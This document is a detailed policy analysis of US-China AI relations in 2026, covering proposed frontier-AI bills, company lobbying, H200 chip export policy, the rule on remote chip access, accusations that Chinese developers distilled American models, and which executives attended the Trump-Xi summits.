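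Voters favour more regulation. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A poll for the newsletter Transformer, published in December, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In a recent Chicago Council survey, a majority of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China. That question was about the relationship as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI agreement, especially one with visible drawbacks.

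### What Congress has proposed

Three bills would give the government permanent powers over frontier developers. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

- The **FRONTIER Act**, which the Democrat Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
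- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a draft by two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before its release.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues think this could let CAISI in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, much longer than the gap of a few months between American and Chinese models.

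These bills regulate American companies, but Washington would need something like them to keep a serious promise to Beijing. If Trump and Xi agreed to hold back models that could design a biological weapon, Trump would currently have to enforce the agreement with a voluntary accord and the threat of prosecution. Schiff's bill would let a regulator refuse to approve such models. The government also can't use the incident channel to warn China about an accident that a company has kept to itself. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required frontier developers to report safety incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to maintain a working way to shut their systems down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

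Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California want the administration to negotiate binding safeguards with Beijing, covering model tests, audits, incident reports and ways to verify compliance. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, their bill would also remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with their Chinese counterparts. The experts could not share company secrets, sensitive security information or anything that helped with distillation. The bill would give CAISI $100 million to develop common testing standards, and Congress would get monthly reports on the negotiations.

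The bill would fix a problem in the 2026 dialogue, which has no publicly named technical team. Its restrictions also answer the objection that scientific talks would leak American technology. But monthly reports to Congress might make it harder to explore a compromise in private, and Beijing could object that the bill leaves chip controls unchanged.

Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Republican Jay Obernolte, who wrote the original package with Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

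### What the companies want

For years American developers argued that regulation would hamper them in a race with China. In September the heads of several of these companies asked for restraint, though they did not drop the argument about China.

In his September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and international cooperation, and said Anthropic would let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than the essay. A draft bill it circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more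 than 50 people. The government would also have to convince a judge, and no agency outside Commerce could suspend a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The bill would also leave a president with fewer ways to carry out a bargain with Beijing.

*Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and said the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination". In the week of Xi's visit, OpenAI also called on governments to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and newly found weaknesses, which is close to what the two presidents then agreed. In June it had asked for compulsory government testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants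 AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such tests would favour large, rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. OpenAI may well be sincere about the risk, but Chinese negotiators have reason to ask whether an American safety test is also a trade barrier.

Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, but neither seems to have taken a public position on the dialogue with China. Both have had business that depended on Beijing's approval. Nvidia sought Beijing's permission to sell its H200 chips in China, and Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.

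### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

Trump and Johnson argue that if American companies slow down, China will overtake them. Whether that is true depends on the measure.

| Measure | Where it appears | Likely effect on US developers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning Beijing about serious incidents | September agreement | Almost no delay |
| Internal monitoring and board review | White House accord | Little delay, since the work runs alongside training |
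| Outside audits | White House accord, FRONTIER Act | Little delay, unless training must stop for the audit |
| Tests before public release | June order (voluntary, by the government), MONITOR Act (compulsory, by independent organisations) | Later sales, but research can continue |
| Government tests before internal use | SAFE AI Act | Slower research, because developers use new models to build the next ones |
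| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act | Slower by design |
| A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Planned bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Advanced development stops until a regulator sets rules |

The race argument is weak against the first three measures, and Trump has accepted all of them in some form. It is hardest to dismiss for testing before release, because 30 days is about a third of the 93-day lead that Claude Fable held over the best Chinese open-weight model in early December. But a fixed 30-day wait would delay every release equally, so the gap between released models would shrink only once, and the companies could keep training during the wait.

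A licence with no deadline would be riskier, because an agency could delay a model for much longer. It could also favour some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary June order might let officials punish companies that had fallen out with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

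When Anthropic's models were suspended in June, the company lost nearly three weeks of service from its best ones, but in December it still had the highest score in Raschka's comparison of public models. This is modest evidence that a developer can pause briefly and keep its lead, since suspending service need not interrupt training.

Limits on capability growth are different, because if the United States adopted them alone, Chinese developers would probably catch up. They might do so more slowly than Johnson fears, since they appear to learn partly from American models and would have less to copy, but the United States would still lose some of its lead. That is a reason to ask China to accept the same limits, which Amodei and Sanders want and Trump has so far refused to discuss.

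Trump's argument also ignores competition among American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another than to any Chinese developer, so a company that slows down alone, as Sacks invited them to do, would lose customers to its American rivals first. Altman seemed to have this in mind when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". A federal rule would at least slow them all at the same time.

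## How do disputes over chips and copied models affect safety talks?

All seven leading Chinese developers are involved in disputes with the United States over chips, alleged model copying, or both. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent need American licences to buy Nvidia's better chips. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax of copying its models. A safety agreement would have to cover the same companies, because they build the models that could cause an incident.

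The disputes make it risky for Chinese developers to be open about their models. A useful incident report might explain which model failed, how its developer trained it and on what hardware. American officials could use the same details to show that the company had rented forbidden chips or trained on Claude's answers. American lawmakers also worry about what their own side might reveal, so the Liccardo-Kiley bill would bar experts from sharing anything that helps with distillation.

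### The H200 chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained restricted.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously refused such sales by default, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider each application individually if the seller meets certain conditions. Nvidia may ship no more than half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised people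 from using the chips remotely. The government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

At first the sales seemed to be going ahead. In January, Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 chips in total. By March, Nvidia had licences and orders and was restarting production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

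The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that by the Beijing summit in May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says unexplained changes on the American side triggered this. It adds that Beijing wanted to support Chinese chipmakers and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory.

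Trump said he and Xi had discussed the H200 at that summit. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls had not been discussed, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Both could be right if the presidents talked about the chip but not the rules for exporting it.

The first sizeable deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China in the summer, with about 10,000 each going to ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that China's economic planning agency still had to approve every order and was directing most of the chips to Hong Kong. They were of little use there because Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 H200s would need roughly 625 megawatts, and all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581.

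In November, around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related licensed chips for the quarter ending 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them to China, without giving a reason. China had already refused most deliveries by then, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

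Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. They have ordered about 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth some $70 billion, but expect only about 1% of them in the coming months because Nvidia can't make enough, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. Beijing seems to care more than the companies do about ending dependence on American suppliers, so a "chips for safety" trade may be worth less to it than its complaints about export controls suggest. The H200 is limited evidence for this, though, because it was an older chip with many conditions attached. Beijing might respond differently to an offer of Blackwells.

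### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it abroad. American rules have barred sales of advanced chips to the overseas offices of Chinese companies since 2023, and BIS repeated this on 31 May 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz. The rules were unclear on whether renting counted. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that foreign clouds supply more than a fifth of China's AI computing power.

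On 16 November, BIS released a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. That is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit is about 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, so a company that stayed under it would struggle to train a frontier model.

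The limit applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. It also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve these companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

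The rule separately requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. In the first five countries, American-owned recipients don't need a licence if BIS receives the required monthly reports. The limit on rented computing power exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. ByteDance could use this exemption to choose which videos to show people, but not to train its language models.

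BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over such services. That history might help a company challenge the rule in court. BIS's position also gives Chinese developers another reason to keep quiet, because one that rented chips in Malaysia in good faith could now incriminate itself by telling American officials how it trained a model.

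The chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, and the National Security Council, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Bessent had said in May that chip licences were Commerce's business, but he pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the Huang affair.

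The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports.

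The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the AI safety talks officials were expected to hold around the Shenzhen summit. The summit went ahead. There was apparently no separate AI session, but neither government has blamed the chip rule for that.

### Copied models

Distillation passes skills from a strong model, called the teacher, to a weaker one, called the student. A developer gives the teacher many tasks, such as programming problems, records its answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. This doesn't copy the teacher's weights, but it saves the developer much of the time and money needed to build those skills independently. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The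 dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In its first formal accusation, in February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

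Anthropic's September accusations were much bigger, naming seven Chinese companies and attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic also said Moonshot had secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One request, from a user Anthropic linked to the Chinese military, concerned a person tracked by surveillance cameras in Chengdu, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

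On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and that people linked to Moonshot were behind a core group of them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) also reports a later claim by anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. None of the three companies had confirmed that claim.

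The table shows how each leading Chinese developer is involved in the two disputes. The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic and cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the companies.

| Developer | Chips | Alleged copying of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cleared by Washington to buy H200s | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| ByteDance | Cleared; received about 10,000 H200s | Not among the seven companies named |
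| Tencent | Cleared; received about 10,000 H200s | Not among the seven companies named |
| DeepSeek | Trained a model on smuggled Blackwells, according to a US official | 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the H200 buyers named in reports | 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| Zhipu | On the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since January 2025 | 3.4 million exchanges, June and July |
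| MiniMax | Not among the H200 buyers named in reports | Over 13 million exchanges, disclosed in February |

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, which come from competitors of the accused companies. IBTimes UK points out that no independent body has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm them. Anthropic counted the traffic it traced to each developer, but those counts don't show how much of the text went into training or how much it improved a model. Just Security's essay, which favours sanctions, concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside.

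Still, three American developers describe similar behaviour. China's internet regulator was also reportedly investigating the claim about forwarded queries, which suggests it didn't consider the claim absurd. That claim therefore has some support from outside Anthropic, while the claim about Astra has very little.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The other accused developers do not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's figures. China's commerce ministry has defended the practice. Critics accuse American developers of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on text taken from the internet, often without permission. That objection has some merit on fairness, but it doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts.

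Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk because copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. This is plausible, since a company that copies a model mainly wants its useful answers and has little reason to collect its refusals. But the company can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends largely on how well it does that.

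### Limits on the models themselves

Both governments have also begun to restrict access to AI models. When the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June 2026, foreign users lost access too, which gave them a reason to prefer open-weight models.

The administration did this without a permanent rule on who may use such models. The Biden government had required a licence to export the weights of advanced models, but BIS never enforced the requirement, and the November chip rule abolished it.

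On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

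The draft could help with safety if it gives Beijing the power to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights, a power the existing chatbot rules don't provide. But the draft could also hinder safety testing, because a Chinese developer might need its government's permission before sending an unreleased model to an American laboratory for testing.

### Do chip controls help or hurt?

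Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls protect a lead that gives the United States time to make AI safer. Training a frontier model takes many chips. If Chinese developers can't get them, American companies and officials have longer to study a dangerous ability before it appears in a model that anyone can download. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has testified that the lack of advanced chips is the "central bottleneck" preventing China from overtaking the United States. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants Congress to tighten the controls and the Commerce Department to cut off chips that Chinese companies obtained unlawfully.

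There is decent evidence that chips matter. DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In one good example of a lead in AI being used for safety, large American banks had months to repair the flaws that Mythos exposed before an open-weight model came close to matching its hacking skills.

But nobody knows how much of that lead the chip controls produced. Distillation can also weaken the controls, since it lets a developer gain abilities it lacks the chips to develop alone. Tighter controls would make copying more attractive, and American companies would need better defences against it. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut data extraction by 90 to 99%, though IBTimes UK's sources say the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI.

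Supporters also say that the controls give Washington leverage. There is less evidence for this, because Washington has hardly tried to use that leverage. American officials refused to negotiate over chips in Geneva in 2024, and the Trump administration later approved H200 sales without publicly asking for a safety commitment in return. BIS's conditions for those sales cover American supply, military use and chip security, but do not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Washington could add such a condition to future licences, although Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it might refuse the chips.

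Opponents argue that the controls destroy trust and push China to build its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of the second point, has an obvious commercial interest in it. The controls clearly cause resentment. They dominated the Chinese side's contribution in Geneva, and Guo now says the latest ones breach the presidents' understandings. Beijing still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in 2026 while strict controls were in force, but resentment could well limit what Chinese officials and companies are willing to disclose.

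The H200 case also complicates the argument about self-reliance. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but much of the later decline came from Beijing blocking chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. Beijing may have learned from years of American restrictions not to depend on a supplier that another government can cut off. If so, lifting the controls now would not restore that dependence.

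A separate Chinese chip supply would make China's AI harder for outsiders to monitor. Under the November rule, overseas data centres are expected to keep records of their customers' identities and owners. If the rule drives those customers to data centres inside China, American officials will lose that information. They would be left with outside estimates like the one Cottier and Bye made for Horinger, where the top of the range was about four times the bottom. That much uncertainty would be a serious problem for any agreement that limited computing power.

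Sanctions over distillation could damage safety talks more directly than the chip controls. Just Security's essay proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then sanctioning the executives, researchers and engineers involved in distillation, and finally sanctioning the companies themselves. It acknowledges that Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. It also recommends exempting safety dialogues at the first stage, which would keep them legal. But engineers who might be sanctioned next are unlikely to travel to Washington to compare test results.

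## Which AI companies attended the summits?

The leading Chinese developers have had almost no part in the summits, even without sanctions on their staff. ByteDance is the only one reported at a Trump-Xi event in 2026. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, was a guest at Xi's banquet in May. OpenAI and Google had nobody in Trump's delegation to Beijing, but both had places at his White House dinner for Xi in September. Anthropic was at neither event.

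The table covers companies that train general-purpose AI models. It leaves out companies that mainly make chips or devices, such as Nvidia and Apple, although their bosses were prominent at both events. For comparison, it includes Xi's 2015 visit to the United States and his 2025 meeting with Chinese entrepreneurs.

| Event | Chinese AI developers | American AI developers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
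| Xi's US visit, September 2015 | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Not comparable: OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet | Chinese executives joined a business roundtable in Seattle |
| Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, Beijing, February 2025 | Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek | None | Participants in a domestic meeting on private business |
| Beijing, May 2026 | ByteDance | SpaceX, Meta | The Americans travelled with Trump as a business delegation; ByteDance's chief was a banquet guest |
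| Washington, September 2026 | None | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX | Guests at a state dinner |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Two earlier meetings

Fifteen Chinese business leaders attended a US-China roundtable in Seattle during Xi's 2015 visit. They included Alibaba's Jack Ma, Tencent's Pony Ma, Baidu's Robin Li and Yang Yuanqing of the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese brands are scarce on Washington's streets*. They did not go on with Xi to Washington to meet President Obama, so the visit is a poor precedent for Chinese executives dining at the White House. *China leaves business leaders at home for Washington summit* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf Times, cites Chinese state media and describes the fifteen as part of Xi's delegation. That may also be right, since a business delegation need not follow a president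 to every city.

The Seattle meeting is also a poor precedent for AI diplomacy. Alibaba attended as an online retailer and Tencent as the owner of WeChat, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax did not exist yet.

The domestic meeting on 17 February 2025 was about the private economy, and no foreign companies took part. It came a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the company famous abroad. State television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the audience with Alibaba's Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma. Six entrepreneurs gave speeches, none of them from those three companies. Baidu's share price fell that day after viewers did not see Robin Li in the footage. Three of the seven leading developers had thus attended a meeting with Xi more than a year before the first of the 2026 summits.

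### Beijing in May

Trump took "some seventeen" American executives to Beijing, according to *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (The Wire China, 2026). *特朗普访华｜中美国宴特朗普大晒冷* (Sing Tao Headline, Hong Kong, 2026) lists 17. Six ran banks, investment firms or card companies: Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, BlackRock, Blackstone, Visa and Mastercard. Five came from electronics companies (Nvidia, Apple, Micron, Qualcomm and Coherent) and two from aerospace companies (Boeing and GE Aerospace). The others represented the grain trader Cargill, the gene-sequencing company Illumina, Meta, and Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX.

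Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, and Meta's Dina Powell McCormick were the only people on the list representing companies that train large AI models. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon was on it.

The delegation's business in Beijing was mostly commercial. A White House official said the aim was to get China to "open up" to American companies (Desmarais, 2026, *These are tech titans in Beijing with Trump*). The official mentioned AI development as one of several economic issues, along with trade barriers. Musk's largest interest in China is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which had built more than 4 million vehicles by October 2025. Apple makes most of its products in China.

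Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined late. RTÉ's *Most powerful US CEOs don't have much to show* reports that the White House had left him off its first list and that Trump picked him up in Alaska on the way to Beijing. His late addition raised hopes of a breakthrough on the stalled H200 sales, but none came.

Besides attending a dinner in Beijing, the Americans met Xi as a group, according to a headline in Xinhua's *Xi holds welcome banquet for Trump* (2026), which calls them "entrepreneurs accompanying Trump". The Straits Times reports that several also met senior Chinese officials and regulators on their own after the presidents had finished.

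#### The Chinese guests

At least ten Chinese business leaders attended Xi's banquet for Trump on 14 May. Sing Tao Headline identified them from footage on the state broadcaster CCTV:

- Liang Rubo of ByteDance
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars
- Yang Yuanqing of Lenovo
- Zhou Yunjie of Haier and Jia Shaoqian of Hisense, both appliance makers
- Zhou Qunfei of Lens Technology, which makes glass for phones
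- Cao Hui of Fuyao, which makes car windows
- Lu Weiding of Wanxiang, a car-parts company
- Liu Tiexiang of Air China's parent company
- He Dongfeng of the aircraft maker COMAC

ByteDance was the most valuable of the ten companies. Its valuation of about $600 billion was nearly three-quarters of the total for the eight companies whose valuations were available. It was also the only one of the ten that was among the seven leading developers. Xiaomi also trains language models, called MiMo, but its main business is phones, appliances and cars.

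The banquet seating followed supply chains. Zhou Qunfei sat between her two biggest customers, Apple's Tim Cook and Musk, according to The Straits Times' *What Xi Jinping's banquet seating chart said about China and America*. HK01's *特朗普訪華｜中美企業家亮相國宴* (2026) puts Huang at the same table, with the heads of Fuyao, Hisense and Wanxiang. Executives from Air China, COMAC, Boeing and GE Aerospace shared another table. HK01 places Liang at neither table. Trump sat only with relatives and with officials from the two delegations, according to The Business Times' *Trump-Xi state dinner*.

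Both Hong Kong outlets place Liang there, as does CNA's *What corporate China's absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says about US-China business* (2026). But he attended as a business guest, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he spoke to anyone about AI safety or that either government had asked him to.

Absences are harder to confirm, because television footage can show that someone attended but may have missed other guests. The ten people identified from it include nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. The Straits Times' column says that Jack Ma and Pony Ma were not there, and that DeepSeek was never likely to feature prominently. The Wire China also found that Beijing had left out some of the country's best-known business leaders. Jack Ma no longer runs Alibaba, so his absence does not rule out that someone else from the company attended. Still,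 the reports together make it unlikely that any leading developer except ByteDance sent a senior figure.

### Washington in September

The White House published its guest list for the state dinner on 24 September, so attendance there is better documented. The list has 134 names, 19 of them on the Chinese side.

Other counts differ only in whom they include. The Indian Express' *Who attended the White House State dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping?* (2026) counts 17 people on the Chinese side because it leaves out two spouses, Xi's wife Peng Liyuan and the ambassador's wife Wang Dan. CNA counts 16 Chinese officials, the same 17 without Xi.

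The Business Times points out that none of the 19 people on the list was a business figure. Most were diplomats, Party officials and economic ministers, including Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Zheng Shanjie, who chairs the National Development and Reform Commission. The list includes nobody from the internet regulator, the science ministry or the industry ministry, which know the most about Chinese AI models.

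On the American side, the invitations went to nearly every large AI developer. The Straits Times' *Full guest list for Trump's state dinner with Xi* includes:

- Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon
- Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla

Musk sat at the presidents' table with Huang, Cook and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to The Straits Times. Xi dined with American technology bosses in Washington, whereas Trump had dined with officials and family in Beijing. The closest thing to a representative of a Chinese AI developer was Jeff Yass, an American investor in ByteDance and TikTok.

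#### Was Anthropic invited?

Nobody from Anthropic is on the list. This stood out because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had clashed with Trump that month over whether to slow AI down. Earlier reports had left Amodei out of the expected guests, but ABC Color's *Musk, Altman y los gigantes de la IA* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed at the time that he was not invited.

Three days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Amodei had missed the dinner because of a scheduling conflict. One of their sources said Trump had then personally invited him to a private White House dinner planned for 27 September. It would be their first one-on-one meeting. A senior official said that some people had advised against such a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

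It seems more likely that Amodei was invited to the state dinner and declined, since a scheduling conflict implies an invitation and Trump was willing to dine with him alone three days later. But the article does not explicitly say that Trump invited him, and a scheduling conflict can also be a polite excuse for a snub by either side.

### How the business delegation failed

For several weeks, Chinese executives seemed likely to attend that dinner. In August, the South China Morning Post reported that the two governments were discussing whether business leaders should travel with Xi. Its later account of what went wrong, published in The Korea Times as *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs*, relies on anonymous sources, and much of it attributes the delay to the White House.

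Two of those sources said the idea came from Washington, which wanted to return the hospitality that American executives had received in May. Beijing accepted in principle and asked what meetings the executives would have and which officials they would see. The White House was slow to answer. Chinese officials took the delay as reluctance but told several companies to have their executives ready to travel at short notice.

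The governments also disagreed about what reciprocity meant. Beijing considered the Americans who had travelled with Trump in May part of his delegation, and therefore a precedent for Xi's visit. According to one source, Washington wanted to apply reciprocity only to senior officials. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Washington had proposed inviting executives, unless it changed its mind or different parts of the administration wanted different things.

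Disagreement over the terms for Chinese investment in the United States was another obstacle. Talks on possible deals, including one involving Chinese batteries, produced no agreement. Trump had told Fox News he would be "OK" with Chinese companies building cars in American plants, but American carmakers and lawmakers opposed the idea, and a source said that "even Trump could not bend his administration" on the matter. This account of the investment dispute does not mention AI.

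Three days before Xi arrived, Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York for the talks that also dealt with the AI incident channel. They discussed the business delegation but still reached no agreement. Bessent and He tried again on 23 September at the World Bank's offices in Washington, also without success. Beijing was unhappy but did not press the point, because it did not want a quarrel over guests to overshadow the visit.

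By then, according to the newspaper, a small group of Chinese executives had travelled to Washington on their own. They still had no invitations to the dinner and spent that evening elsewhere in the city.

#### A rival account

China left its business leaders "at home", according to the headline of an AFP report in Gulf Times. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told AFP he understood that Beijing had wanted to bring some chief executives but that the plan "fell apart" over internal bureaucracy and visa problems. He said some of the companies were in sensitive sectors such as AI, semiconductors and batteries. Steve Tsang of the SOAS China Institute offered a simpler explanation, that business deals were not Xi's priority. China's foreign ministry had refused to say whether a trade delegation would travel with him.

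The accounts agree that Xi arrived without a business delegation and that no Chinese company had a guest at the White House dinner. Chen and the South China Morning Post's sources also both say that Beijing had been willing to send executives.

The reports conflict over where the executives were. The evidence favours the South China Morning Post, because The New York Times' own sources, three people familiar with the executives' travel, said that several top figures from Chinese companies had reached Washington shortly before the summit, separately from Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since AFP's report says only that executives were absent from the visit, and "at home" could be a headline writer's way of saying that Xi did not bring them.

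The New York Times reported that it was unclear whether anyone had invited the executives to the dinner. The claim that they travelled to attend it and waited for invitations that never arrived therefore comes only from the South China Morning Post's sources.

The accounts also differ over the cause. Visa trouble may have kept some executives in China, but it can't explain why others who were already in Washington did not get into the White House. Another possible obstacle, according to ABC Color, citing The New York Times, is that several of China's biggest internet and car companies are on American lists of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, which would have made it awkward to seat their executives at an official dinner. More than one of these explanations could be true, and neither government has given its own.

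#### Who was on the list of candidates?

Reuters named eight companies under consideration, according to The Straits Times:

- the electric-car maker BYD
- Xiaomi
- the battery makers CATL and Gotion
- Hisense
- Wanxiang
- the state-owned Bank of China
- the food company COFCO

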